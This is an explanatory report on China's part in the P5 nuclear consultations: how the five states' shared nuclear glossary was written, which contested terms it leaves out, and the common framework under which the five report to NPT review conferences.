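# China in the P5 process: the nuclear glossary, reports to NPT conferences, and what they suggest for AI transparency

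## The five nuclear-weapon states and their promise to report

The P5 process is a series of informal consultations, held since 2009, among officials of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States about their countries' obligations under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The meetings have produced a joint glossary of nuclear terms, which China led the others in writing, and a set of shared headings under which each government reports on how it carries out the treaty. Both bear on how open China is willing to be about a dangerous technology. American and Chinese experts have since written glossaries of terms for artificial intelligence (AI), and the nuclear documents offer more than a decade of evidence about what such efforts lead to.

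### The treaty and its reviews

The NPT rests on a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, states that have them promise to pursue disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and only five states qualify. China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, did not join until 1992, the same year as France, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026* from MP-IDSA, an Indian defence research institute. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not recognise them as nuclear-weapon states.

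The name "P5" comes from the United Nations Security Council, where the same five states hold the permanent seats. *The "P5 Process" History and What to Expect in 2015* (Chandley, 2015) calls the name inaccurate because a permanent seat has no legal connection to nuclear-weapon status under the NPT, but the name is still in use.

The disarmament half of the NPT bargain is in Article VI, which obliges every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament and on a treaty of general disarmament. It sets no deadline for results and no limit on arsenals, and nothing in the NPT requires a nuclear-weapon state to tell the others how many weapons it has. The five often point out that Article VI binds all members. Many of the other members answer that only the five have recognised arsenals to give up. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament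 official, warned in May 2026 that the five cannot expect non-proliferation to hold while they neglect their own side of the bargain.

The parties hold a four-week review conference about every five years. A preparatory committee meets beforehand, usually in three yearly sessions, to settle the agenda and procedure and start discussing the substance. A final document needs unanimous approval, as Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) explains, so a single government can block it. The parties last adopted one in 2010, and the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without agreement. In 2026 the president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, wrote four versions of a text but did not put the last one forward for adoption after disagreement over a paragraph on Iran ended the final attempt at consensus.

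The preparatory sessions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 also agreed nothing of substance, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), an American research centre. In 2023 Russia and Iran even objected to the usual practice of filing the chair's factual summary as a working paper. The next review conference is due in 2031, and until then the 2010 document remains the latest that all members have accepted.

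### Actions 5, 20 and 21

The main part of that document is the 2010 Action Plan, a list of 64 actions on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Three of the actions deal with what the nuclear-weapon states should tell everyone else.

In Action 5, the conference called on the five to engage with one another on disarmament, including reducing the number and role of their weapons and increasing transparency and mutual confidence. It also asked them to report their progress to the preparatory committee in 2014. In Action 20, it asked all parties for regular reports on how the plan is going. The five cited Action 20 in 2014 when they encouraged other members to submit reports too.

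Action 21 is the most specific about how the five should report. It encourages them to adopt "a standard reporting form" without delay and to settle "appropriate reporting intervals". A common form would let readers compare one state's declaration with another's. But the stated purpose is "voluntarily providing standard information without prejudice to national security".

Under that wording, the five states are "encouraged" but not obliged to act. Nobody defined the standard information, so a government could satisfy the text with either an essay on its doctrine or a table of warheads. Each state decides for itself what national security forbids it to publish, and the text doesn't specify how many years "appropriate" means. Chandley criticizes the whole plan for lacking timelines.

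The 2014 deadline in Action 5 is an exception, and apparently an important one. *The Art of the Possible* (Berger and Chalmers, 2014) reports that many non-nuclear states believed the five had started reporting only because the plan contained a deadline. All five submitted reports that year under headings they had agreed among themselves, with no requirement to give figures.

### Three things a state can offer

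Whether those reports count as openness depends on what readers want to learn from them. A state can be transparent about its policy, meaning its doctrine, intentions and commitments. China's no-first-use pledge, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, is an example of policy transparency. Other governments learn from it what China says it would do in a war, but not how large its nuclear force is.

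Force transparency means disclosing numbers, types, locations or stocks of material. Berger and Chalmers note that by 2014 France, the United Kingdom and the United States were publishing some aggregate information about their warheads and delivery vehicles (the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them), while China and Russia were unwilling to. A published total is more useful to a military planner than a pledge, but the planner still has to trust the government that published it.

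Verification reduces that dependence on trust. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, inspectors from each country visited the other's bases to check the numbers it had declared. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, according to documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

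States decide separately what to show a rival on reciprocal terms and what to publish for everyone. In 2014 Russia declined to publish the kind of totals that the three Western states did, yet it was admitting American inspectors to its missile bases under a treaty that gave it the same access in return. These kinds of disclosure therefore don't form a single scale with policy at the bottom and inspection at the top.

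In discussions of the P5 process, "transparency" has usually had the weaker sense. Berger and Chalmers define it as publishing unverified information to build confidence among the five states and to show other NPT members that the five are complying with the treaty.

### From a British proposal to a standing forum

The P5 process began with British proposals. In June 2007 Margaret Beckett, then British Foreign Secretary, argued for engaging the other four states on transparency and confidence-building, and for involving them in tests of future verification methods. In February 2008 Des Browne, the Defence Secretary, addressed the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating body in Geneva. He offered to host a technical conference where the five states' nuclear weapons laboratories would work on problems in verifying disarmament, such as how to confirm that a warhead has been dismantled.

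There was a diplomatic motive as well. The 2005 review conference had failed to agree a final document, and a second failure in 2010 looked possible. As Hoell and Persbo (2020) recount in *Overcoming disunity*, a study based on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts, a visible dialogue among the five could help to persuade the other members that they took their obligations seriously. (Some accounts date the process from 2007 for this reason, though the first formal conference came two years later.)

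By the time that conference met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009, policy officials had largely replaced the laboratory scientists and the agenda had widened. The joint statement, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026), mentions verification, but also shared definitions of nuclear terms, exchanges on doctrine and capabilities, and voluntary transparency. Its tone is harmonious, but Chandley, citing an American embassy cable released by WikiLeaks, describes an uncomfortable meeting at which some delegations disclosed much more than others. France, Britain and the United States were ready to agree on a joint response to nuclear weapons accidents, but China and Russia were not, and in the statement the five states undertook only to consider ways to cooperate.

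The five then divided the work. China took the glossary, France took reporting and Britain took verification. Verification produced the fewest joint results. Experts from the five met in London in April 2012, where Britain presented lessons from its research with Norway on verifying warhead dismantlement, but other nuclear-weapon states disliked involving a country without nuclear weapons. Most of the practical research stayed bilateral, between Britain and either Norway or the United States.

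The five therefore made less progress on disarmament verification, the subject for which Browne had proposed the meetings, and instead brought definitions and reports to the other NPT members. One ambassador from the group told Hoell and Persbo that the focus had moved from verification to building trust and transparency. That is a fair description, but the new work was also less intrusive, because a government can agree on definitions and report on itself without admitting inspectors.

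### How the process works

The P5 process has no charter or secretariat. The five states take turns as coordinator, in principle for a year at a time, and the coordinator's diplomats organise the formal conference and manage the other work, as the Arms Control Association's *France to Coordinate P5 Process* (2021) describes. At the level below the conference, "principals", who are senior officials at about the rank of under-secretary or deputy foreign minister, meet often on the margins of UN sessions. Ambassadors meet in Geneva and, to discuss peaceful uses of nuclear energy, in Vienna.

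Working groups handle particular subjects. In 2019 the five states adopted their first formal workplan, which had five items. By the following year China was running the meetings on the glossary and leading the discussions on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia. Britain led on nuclear doctrines, and France led on a possible treaty to ban the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that weapons need. The fifth group dealt with peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

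The P5 process works by consensus, even on meeting arrangements. Thomas Countryman, a former American assistant secretary of state, complains in *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025) that long disagreements over dates, venues, agendas and the rank of participants have served as an excuse for doing less. But officials who take part told Hoell and Persbo that the format has to stay flexible to adjust to events. They warned against treating it as a permanent structure, since even the 2019 workplan might not have a successor.

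The public sees little of these meetings. A formal conference normally ends with a joint statement or a briefing by the host, and a lesser meeting may get a press release of a few lines. The group publishes no minutes. Browne himself later called it "a cartel", disappointed at how little disarmament had followed.

Officials regard the charge of secrecy as unfair. Since 2015 the five have briefed the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve countries without nuclear weapons, and one official said that other states need only ask. But at the London conference in 2020, the five declined to give specific examples of misunderstandings that their talks on doctrine had addressed. Hoell and Persbo suspect that the five wanted to spare individual governments embarrassment. The participants say the talks are valuable, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check this.

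The order of coordinators has been less regular than the rule suggests.

| Period | Coordinator | Formal conference or other meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | United Kingdom | 1st: London, 3–4 September 2009 |
| 2011 | France | 2nd: Paris, 30 June–1 July 2011 |
| 2012 | United States | 3rd: Washington, 27–29 June 2012 |
| 2013 | Russia | 4th: Geneva, 18–19 April 2013 |
| 2014 | China | 5th: Beijing, 14–15 April 2014 |
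| 2015 | United Kingdom | 6th: London, 4–5 February 2015 |
| 2016 | United States | 7th: Washington, 14–15 September 2016 |
| 2017 to mid-2018 | France, then Russia, due to host | No formal conference |
| July 2018 to 2019 | China | 8th: Beijing, 30 January 2019 |
| 2019 to 2020 | United Kingdom | 9th: London, 12–13 February 2020 |
| From September 2020 | France | 10th: Paris, 2–3 December 2021 |
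| 2022 to 2023 | United States, by the order of rotation | No formal conference |
| 2023 to 2024 | Russia | Working-level meetings: Riyadh, February 2024; Geneva, July 2024 |
| 2024 to 2025 | China | Expert-level meeting: Dubai, December 2024 |
| September 2025 to summer 2026 | United Kingdom | Two meetings by December 2025 |
| Since summer 2026 | France | Unpublicised meeting: New York, October 2026 |

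The first gap followed a decline in relations among the five. France offered in 2015 to host the next conference and planned again to host in 2017, but Paris did not host a second conference until December 2021. The five stayed in contact at lower levels during the gap, and China restarted the formal meetings after it became coordinator in July 2018.

The second gap has lasted longer. The Paris conference prepared the way for a statement by the five leaders in January 2022 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month. Countryman wrote in March 2025 that senior contacts had almost stopped since the invasion, though officials two bureaucratic levels lower still met, less frequently, to discuss nuclear posture and risk reduction. Some participants told him that talks at that level are often more substantive.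 They are also easier to ignore, because these officials have less power to commit their governments to anything new.

Britain chaired the P5 process through the 2026 review conference, and France confirmed in its closing statement there that it would take over in the summer. The French foreign minister had already named subjects for the coming year, including a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. This subject is especially relevant to China, which in 2020 was the only one of the five that had not declared such a moratorium, according to Hoell and Persbo.

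Officials from the five states met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. They did not publicise the meeting, and the diplomats who confirmed it spoke anonymously, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). When that account appeared in November, none of the five governments had publicly described the discussions.

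## How the nuclear glossary was written and what it defines

When the five states divided their work and China took charge of the glossary, Chinese experts already had some experience compiling one. In 2007 and 2008, Chinese and American scientists had compiled a bilingual glossary of nuclear security terms outside government channels. It included nuclear strategy terms that the five governments later left out of theirs.

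### The scientists' glossary of 2008

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, ran the project with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. The Chinese scientists worked from the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, which also does research for China's nuclear weapons programme. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains American warheads, funded the project. The plan was to list and translate about 1,000 terms in 18 months and define only about 100 of them.

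As well as defining terms, the organisers hoped to learn how each country used them and what it assumed in doing so. The finished glossary, which the National Academies published in 2008, gives several meanings for "active defense", for example. The first note in the entry describes active defence as China's military strategy: China strikes only after an enemy has struck, prepares for war in order to prevent it, and counterattacks if war comes anyway. A second note gives the American meaning, limited attacks and counterattacks to deny a contested position to an enemy. A third covers missile defence, where the term means intercepting missiles or their warheads. Two officers could agree on the merits of active defence while one meant a national strategy and the other a battlefield tactic. The scientists printed both of these meanings and did not look for a compromise.

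The scientists were also willing to define terms related to threats. A note under "compellence" explains that a state compels an adversary to stop something already under way, but deters it from doing something in future. Other entries cover strikes on an enemy's forces, strikes on its population and industry, and the percentage of a country's missiles kept on alert. The scientists also explained "assassin's mace", a throwing weapon in classical Chinese novels that has become a metaphor for a special skill used at a critical moment.

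According to the National Academies, the scientists' project led to the five governments' glossary. The governments' account starts in 2011 and doesn't mention the scientists. Several headwords in the two glossaries match, even unwieldy ones such as "book inventory of a material balance area". But both groups may have taken them from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material and publishes its own glossaries. The scientists' project probably helped, if only by giving Chinese experts a tested English vocabulary, but it is hard to tell from the two texts how much.

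### Three meetings in Beijing

At their 2011 Paris conference, the five states set up a working group, led by China, to write the shared definitions. They approved its work plan in Washington the next year. The group met formally in Beijing for two days each September from 2012 to 2014, and the experts kept in touch between meetings.

The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) is a book of more than 240 pages in English, Chinese, French and Russian, printed by China Atomic Energy Press in April 2015. China submitted it to the United Nations for all five governments with a *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015), in time for that year's review conference. In the foreword, the five governments presented it as a step in carrying out Action 5.

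China's reasons for wanting this task are partly inferred. A viewpoint on China's role from the European Leadership Network (2020), a London think tank, describes the discussions of terms as an important transparency measure on the five states' nuclear policies. On that view, a government can be transparent without publishing any numbers. The glossary gave China something to show the other NPT members when the three Western states were publishing some totals for their forces and China was not. It also gave China the chair of the group, which met in Beijing. A Chinese press printed the book, and Chinese diplomats delivered it.

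### The second phase

In 2015 the five wrote that they intended "to eventually revise and update" the glossary. They took no formal step until January 2019, when their Beijing conference ended the first long gap in the P5 process and launched a second phase. The working group met in Beijing in February, August and December of that year and in London in February 2020, and finished the text in 2021. The P5 (2021) submitted it in a working paper dated 31 December 2021, for a review conference then due to open on 4 January 2022. The paper is a one-page note linking to the glossary on the website of China's mission in New York.

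The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) supplements the 2015 edition, although its label, "2022 edition", suggests a replacement. The foreword describes the contents as "60 new terms", and none of the 60 headwords is in the index of the 2015 book. The closest match is "enrichment plant", which resembles the 2015 entry "isotope separation (enrichment) plant". A reader who wants the agreed meaning of "nuclear weapon" or "nuclear disarmament" still has to open the 2015 edition, which the working paper links to in a footnote. The Chinese foreword may have added to the confusion, because it gives the total as 60 terms without the word "new".

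The foreword also describes China's role differently. In 2015 the group had worked "under the leadership" of China, while in 2022 China was "coordinating the joint efforts" of all five. The Chinese text has the same softer verb. The change may mean little, but all five governments had to accept the wording. In the first foreword the five also promised revisions, whereas in the second they promise only more discussion of the topics in the glossary and do not commit to a third edition.

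### What the entries cover

The reported figure of 227 terms for the first edition is correct, as a count of the numbered entries confirms.

| Chapter | 2015 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control and disarmament | 15 | 9 |
| Nuclear testing and monitoring | 25 | 4 |
| Production of nuclear material | 28 | 7 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 55 | 6 |
| Nuclear energy | 27 | 10 |
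| Nuclear safety and security | 15 | 10 |
| Verification, monitoring and inspection | No separate chapter | 12 |
| Appendix | 62 | 2 |
| Total | 227 | 60 |

The 2015 total slightly overstates how many terms the working group defined, because 40 of the 62 entries in the appendix only give the names of organisations and treaties in four languages. Without them, the 2015 edition defines 187 terms, and the two editions together define 247.

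Twenty-four of the glossary's 287 entries cover arms control and disarmament, the subject on which other NPT members most want to hear from the five. Most of these define hardware, such as "ballistic missile", "detonator" and "primary stage" (the fission device that sets off a thermonuclear weapon). Only seven deal with policy: four from the 2015 edition (nuclear arms control, arms reduction, disarmament and parity) and three that the five added in 2022 (de-targeting, declaratory policy and positive security assurances).

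The page counts are even more lopsided. In 2015 the chapter on arms control and disarmament has ten pages and the one on non-proliferation has 103. Much of the longer chapter concerns IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to detect any diversion of civil nuclear material to weapons. In 2022 the arms control chapter has seven pages and the safeguards chapter has fourteen, although the safeguards chapter defines fewer terms. It is longer mainly because of the entry "safeguards conclusions", a long passage from an IAEA glossary that takes up more than six pages across four languages.

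The working group credited outside sources for 27 of the 60 definitions in the 2022 edition. Of these, 23 come from the IAEA, two from export guidelines that the IAEA circulates for a group of supplier countries, and two from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. All 27 are in the chapters on materials, safeguards, energy, and safety and security. In the chapters on arms control and verification, the five states had to settle the wording among themselves.

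### Agreement in four languages

The working group decided by consensus, so any one of the five governments could keep a term out. Each definition also had to work in Chinese, English, French and Russian. (The European Leadership Network's viewpoint gives the number of languages as five, perhaps because there are five states.) Both conditions favoured technical terms, which governments have little reason to dispute, and IAEA terms in particular. The agency works in all four languages, so its terms already have official translations.

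Even a chapter title could be hard to translate. English speakers distinguish nuclear safety, which is about accidents, from nuclear security, which is about theft and sabotage. The French text uses *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security, although in everyday French *sécurité* often means safety. Russian has one word for both, and the Russian text marks security by adding the adjective "physical". A negotiator relying on an ordinary dictionary could easily talk about preventing theft while a counterpart thought they were discussing accidents. A glossary is modestly useful here because it settles which terms correspond.

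The translations also differ in substance. The English text defines "nuclear stockpile stewardship", the maintenance of warheads without explosive tests, as something any country might do, but the French headword calls it an American programme. In the verification chapter, the English text refers to states that have joined an international "agreement" or "arrangement" without explaining how the two differ. In several entries, the French text adds that an arrangement is not legally binding. "Nuclear declaratory policy" concerns nuclear forces in English, French and Chinese, but only the use of those forces in Russian.

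One discrepancy is simply a mistake. Spontaneous fission happens when a heavy nucleus splits without an outside trigger. The English entry adds that the process is otherwise the same as neutron-induced fission, while the Russian entry says it is completely different. No government had a political interest in that sentence, which may be why nobody caught the error.

### Definitions from the second edition

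The entries from 2022 give a fair idea of what the five could agree on when they wrote for themselves.

"De-target" means a risk reduction measure in which missile systems "are not targeted on the national territory of any state in peacetime". The definition covers missiles but not bombers, applies only in peacetime, and allows a government to aim its missiles at the open ocean. It doesn't address how fast a crew could restore the old targets, or how anyone outside the command system would know whether they had. The five states had little to lose by agreeing to it, because they had already declared together at the 2000 review conference that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at any state. Neither edition has an entry for de-alerting, which would change how a force operates by lengthening the time it needs before it can launch.

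The five define "nuclear declaratory policy" as "policy related to nuclear forces that is promulgated through public statements and documents". China's no-first-use pledge fits this definition, as would a public threat to strike first. All five have policies that fit it, and it leaves open whether a declared policy has to match a government's actual war plans. Specialists usually contrast declaratory policy with employment policy, the plans for using the weapons, and doubts about a pledge such as China's are mostly about whether the two match. Neither edition of the glossary has an entry for employment policy.

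"Nuclear warhead dismantlement" is more useful. It means taking a warhead apart, "including the physical separation of high explosives from special nuclear materials". A warhead needs its conventional explosive to compress the nuclear material, so once the two are apart it can no longer produce a nuclear explosion. An inspector could in principle confirm this separation, and British and Norwegian researchers had worked on the kind of problem that starts from such an event. The definition is still incomplete, because "special nuclear material" is a term from American law that the glossary does not define, although the 2015 edition includes the IAEA's "special fissionable material". The entry also stops at separation, so a government that stored the parts and later reassembled the warhead would still have dismantled it in this sense.

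The new verification chapter contains the best work in either edition. The 2015 book had a section with the same title, but most of its terms came from IAEA inspections of civil nuclear material. The 2022 chapter is about arms control, and it addresses a problem that arises when one country lets another measure a warhead. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged the instrument, while the host fears that the inspectors have hidden something inside it or that it will reveal how the warhead works.

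The working group gave each of these fears its own term. "Equipment authentication" is the process by which the inspecting side becomes confident that the equipment gives true readings and that nobody has altered or replaced it. "Equipment certification" is the process by which the inspected side becomes confident that the equipment is safe, has "no covert technical capabilities" and will not reveal secrets. The two words are nearly interchangeable in everyday English, but confusing them in a treaty would give the wrong country the right to open the equipment. A third term, "information barrier", covers the hardware, software or procedures that hold back classified information unrelated to the inspection but let through the measurement the inspectors need. For example, a device might show only a green light if the object meets the agreed criteria for a warhead.

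By agreeing to this chapter, China accepted a common vocabulary for inspections of nuclear weapons. It did not accept any inspections.

### The terms they left out

The English indexes make it easy to check which of the contested terms got an entry.

| Term | 2015 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| No first use | No entry | No entry; "nuclear declaratory policy" is the nearest |
| Deterrence | No entry | No entry |
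| Strategic stability | No entry; "nuclear parity" is the nearest | No entry |
| Deployed weapon | No entry, but "deployed" appears in the definition of "nuclear arms reduction" | No entry |
| Non-strategic weapon | No entry, but "nonstrategic" appears in the same definition | No entry |
| Negative security assurance | No entry | No entry, although "positive security assurances" has one |
| Transparency | Entry in the appendix | "Transparency measure", also in the appendix |

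The glossary has no entry for "no first use", which is striking because China led the project and had proposed a treaty on the subject to the other four in 1994. The European Leadership Network's viewpoint still recommends the idea, but none of the four has accepted it. A neutral definition need not have committed them to anything, but it would have given official standing to a concept they reject. The five publish no drafts or minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether China asked for an entry.

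Security assurances show the effect of consensus more clearly. A positive assurance is a promise to help a non-nuclear member of the NPT if someone attacks or threatens it with nuclear weapons. All five have given that promise in similar terms. A negative assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against such a state. China gives it without conditions, while the other four attach differing conditions. The five defined the positive assurance, on which they agree.

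Officials from all five governments use the term "strategic stability", often with different meanings, and a glossary might have shown how much those meanings differ. The strategic policy section of the 2015 glossary contains only one entry, "nuclear parity". It defines the term as forces perceived to be approximately equal, without specifying whose perception counts. In their 2008 glossary, scientists had printed the Chinese and American meanings of "active defense" next to each other. The five governments chose to give each term a single definition, so they left out terms on which they could not agree.

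The glossary work was supposed to increase transparency, and the 2015 glossary includes an entry for the term. It defines transparency as a state's "voluntary disclosure of information relating to its national security policies", on the principle of undiminished security for all. The definition focuses on policy and mentions capabilities only at the end, as something a state may give assurances about, so China could be fully transparent under it without ever publishing a warhead total.

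The 2022 entry for "transparency measure" goes a little further. A measure may be "voluntary or agreed", and it provides information on "plans, activities or capabilities". A binding agreement between two states to exchange figures could therefore count as a transparency measure. The entry just before it, "information exchange", covers that kind of reciprocal disclosure. Because the definition uses "or", a state can meet it by providing information about its plans alone, without revealing its capabilities.

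### From a definition to a count

A definition used to limit weapons has to explain a word and also settle whether a particular object counts toward the limit, and as how many. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, is a good comparison because the working group seems to have borrowed from its vocabulary. The entries for "self-contained dispensing mechanism" and "reentry vehicle" closely follow the American–Russian treaty language. A reentry vehicle is the part of a missile that survives the fall back through the atmosphere and carries a weapon to its target.

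The working group dropped the minimum ranges that New START uses to define missiles. The 2015 glossary defines a submarine-launched ballistic missile as any ballistic missile "of a type, any one of which" a submarine has carried or launched. New START's definition is nearly the same but also requires a range of more than 600 kilometres. The glossary also defines a launcher for intercontinental ballistic missiles without defining the missile, which New START defines as a land-based one with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Without the distances, two governments could use the same definition and produce different lists of missiles.

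New START defined the weapons it covered and then set rules for counting them. A missile counted as deployed when it was in or on a deployed launcher. Each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, and so did each deployed heavy bomber, however many bombs or cruise missiles it could carry. The bomber rule was artificial, but both governments applied it in the same way. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and check how many reentry vehicles were on it.

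Suppose a country has 100 land-based intercontinental missiles carrying one reentry vehicle each, 50 submarine missiles carrying four each, 20 bombers carrying ten weapons each, and 100 spare missile warheads in storage. Under the New START rules, which count each bomber as one warhead, it has 100 + 200 + 20 = 320 warheads. Counting every bomber weapon raises the total to 500, and adding the spares raises it to 600. The P5 glossary doesn't specify which total the government should report.

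The nearest entry is "nuclear arms reduction", which the five define as a decrease in a state's deployed "and/or" non-deployed, strategic "and/or" non-strategic warheads, or in the launchers and vehicles that deliver them. If the country scraps 50 of its spare warheads, that is an arms reduction under this definition, but its New START total stays at 320. If it instead keeps the spares and moves two warheads from each of its 50 submarine missiles into storage, its New START total falls by 100, to 220. This is also an arms reduction, because fewer warheads are deployed, but the country still owns all 600. The definition doesn't distinguish between the many kinds of decrease it covers, and "deployed" and "nonstrategic", which might help, have no entries of their own.

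The Russian text of the 2022 edition uses *boegolovka* for a reentry vehicle and the same word with the adjective "nuclear" for a nuclear warhead. By the glossary's definition, however, a reentry vehicle need not hold a nuclear charge and may be used only to test delivery. American and Russian negotiators could accept such overlaps because they had a counting rule, which the P5 do not have.

### No legal or political effect

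According to the foreword in both editions, the glossary has "no legal status". It does not change the meaning of any term in an international agreement, an international commitment or a national law, and the terms may have other meanings in other contexts. The definitions also do not commit the five, or any other country, "in any legally or politically binding way" to a position in discussions of existing or future agreements.

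The legal part of this disclaimer is ordinary caution. Lawyers interpreting a treaty can take account of what the parties later agreed it means. The 2015 edition defines nuclear disarmament as the process leading to a world without nuclear weapons, together with "any measure contributing" to it, and adds that the term can also refer to the final state. A non-nuclear government might cite the reference to a world without nuclear weapons to argue that Article VI of the NPT obliges the five to eliminate their arsenals, while one of the five might cite "any measure contributing" to argue that any small step fulfils the article. The disclaimer is meant to prevent the definition from being used for either argument.

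The reference to political commitments goes further than legal caution requires. Governments often make promises that no court could enforce but that other states expect them to keep. The 2015 appendix describes a "code of conduct" as typically this kind of political commitment and not a legal obligation, so the five states' own terminology makes their glossary less binding than a code of conduct. A Chinese negotiator could accept the definition of "on-site inspection" in the working group and later reject it in treaty talks without breaking any promise.

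The disclaimer probably made the glossary possible, because governments are more willing to accept a sentence about warhead dismantlement if nobody can quote it against them later. For the same reason, a government's agreement to a definition is weak evidence of how it will behave when the same word appears in a binding text.

### The dispute over its value

Critics find the glossary trivial, and much in the documents supports them. After years of work, the P5 gave other NPT members definitions of terms such as radiation sickness, yellowcake and disaster relief. Nearly half of the second edition comes from publications that were already public. One borrowed entry, on safety limits, contains the garbled phrase "the value of a value of quantity".

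The complaint is part of a wider one. The European Leadership Network's viewpoint acknowledges that some non-nuclear states, especially supporters of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, accuse the five of taking only limited steps towards disarmament. Its author, who is sympathetic to China, contrasts the glossary with the meagre results on verification and the lack of progress on the nuclear test ban. In a foreword for the European Leadership Network (2020), Des Browne counted the common definitions among the group's achievements, though the group had disappointed him.

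Defenders reply that the discussions mattered more than the book, because officials learn more from arguing about a term than readers learn from the resulting definition. The European Leadership Network's viewpoint argues that the discussions promote trust and reduce misunderstandings and miscalculations among the five. The organisers of the 2008 project reasoned similarly when they insisted that translation was not enough.

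This is plausible, and parts of the glossary support it. The experts could hardly have distinguished authentication from certification without discussing what a host and an inspector each need to protect. The broader wording on transparency in 2022 also suggests that somebody reopened the subject after 2015. But the argument works best for terms on which the five states differ, and most entries are not of that kind. Discussing a term like "boiling water reactor" doesn't clear up many dangerous misunderstandings. The officials may have had long and useful arguments about deterrence or strategic stability and left those terms out because they could not agree. If so, the glossary does not record the most valuable part of the work.

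## The common form for national reports

When the five governments could not agree how to define a nuclear term, they left it out of the glossary. They took a similar approach to their national reports, agreeing on a list of headings, the common reporting framework, and letting each government decide what to write under them.

### When the five agreed

Other NPT members wanted a standard form before the 2010 Action Plan. *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (Hartwell, 2026) describes a 2008 Japanese proposal for reports on stockpiles, dismantlement, fissile material and doctrine. In 2010 Australia and New Zealand suggested four categories, including the numbers of warheads and delivery vehicles. The review conference that year took up the idea in Action 21 but left the form's contents to the five nuclear-weapon states.

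The five first discussed the form as a group in 2012. According to the joint statements reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they "considered proposals for a standard reporting form" in Washington that June. In Geneva in April 2013, they decided to continue the work under French leadership. In Beijing on 14 and 15 April 2014, they welcomed a consensus on the framework and shared the reports they had written under it. They then submitted the reports to the preparatory committee, which opened in New York on 28 April.

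Sources date the agreement to either 2013 or 2014. In August 2023 the chair of an NPT working group referred to the "2013 common reporting framework", while other accounts place the agreement just before the 2014 committee. The joint statements show that the five were still discussing the form on 19 April 2013. France's first report (2014) mentions a summit of 24 and 25 March 2014 as past and a ceremony due at the end of March as still to come, so French officials were already filling in the headings by late March. The five probably reached agreement in 2013, since a government needs some months to write and clear a 22-page report, but they announced it only in April 2014.

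### Fourteen headings

The framework has three sections, one for each part of the NPT bargain. *Implementation of the Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions* (Mukhatzhanova 2015) lists fourteen headings, four of them on disarmament.

| Section | Heading | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | National security policies, doctrine and activities associated with nuclear weapons | Why the state has nuclear weapons and when it might use them |
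| Disarmament | Nuclear weapons, arms control (including disarmament) and verification | Forces, reductions, nuclear testing, fissile material |
| Disarmament | Transparency and confidence-building measures | Published information, site visits, notices of missile launches |
| Disarmament | Other related issues | Whatever else the state thinks relevant |
| Non-proliferation | Safeguards | Inspections of civil nuclear material |
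| Non-proliferation | Export controls | Licences for nuclear goods and technology |
| Non-proliferation | Nuclear security | Protection against theft and sabotage |
| Non-proliferation | Nuclear-weapon-free zones | Regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons |
| Non-proliferation | Compliance and other issues | Disputes over particular countries, withdrawal from the NPT |
| Non-proliferation | Other contributions | Any further measures |
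| Peaceful uses | Promoting peaceful uses | Civil nuclear cooperation |
| Peaceful uses | Technical assistance through the IAEA | Money and expertise for other members |
| Peaceful uses | Nuclear safety and civil nuclear liability | Preventing accidents, compensating for damage |
| Peaceful uses | Other related issues | Any further measures |

(Hartwell also describes a final section for other steps to carry out or strengthen the treaty, which Mukhatzhanova's list does not include.)

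The French report shows how much freedom the headings allow. Under doctrine, France said it would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence. It said it deliberately leaves those circumstances undefined so that an attacker cannot calculate the risk. Under the second heading, it declared fewer than 300 warheads and none in reserve. Under "other", it described its work on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions.

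France was often more exact about civil and closed facilities than about its weapons. It reported 336 inspections in 2013 by Euratom, the European nuclear authority, and 26 by the IAEA. It also reported removing 1,200 kilometres of piping from the Pierrelatte plant, which had enriched uranium for French weapons. But the disarmament section doesn't give the amount of weapons uranium or plutonium that France still holds.

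### What the headings leave open

In its report, France described the framework as "common categories for topics under which relevant information is reported". Each government decides what is relevant. The headings fix the topics and their order, so a reader can find the French and Russian passages on arms control in the same place. Mukhatzhanova thought this was the main benefit of the first reports, which gathered scattered information in one document but contained little new information.

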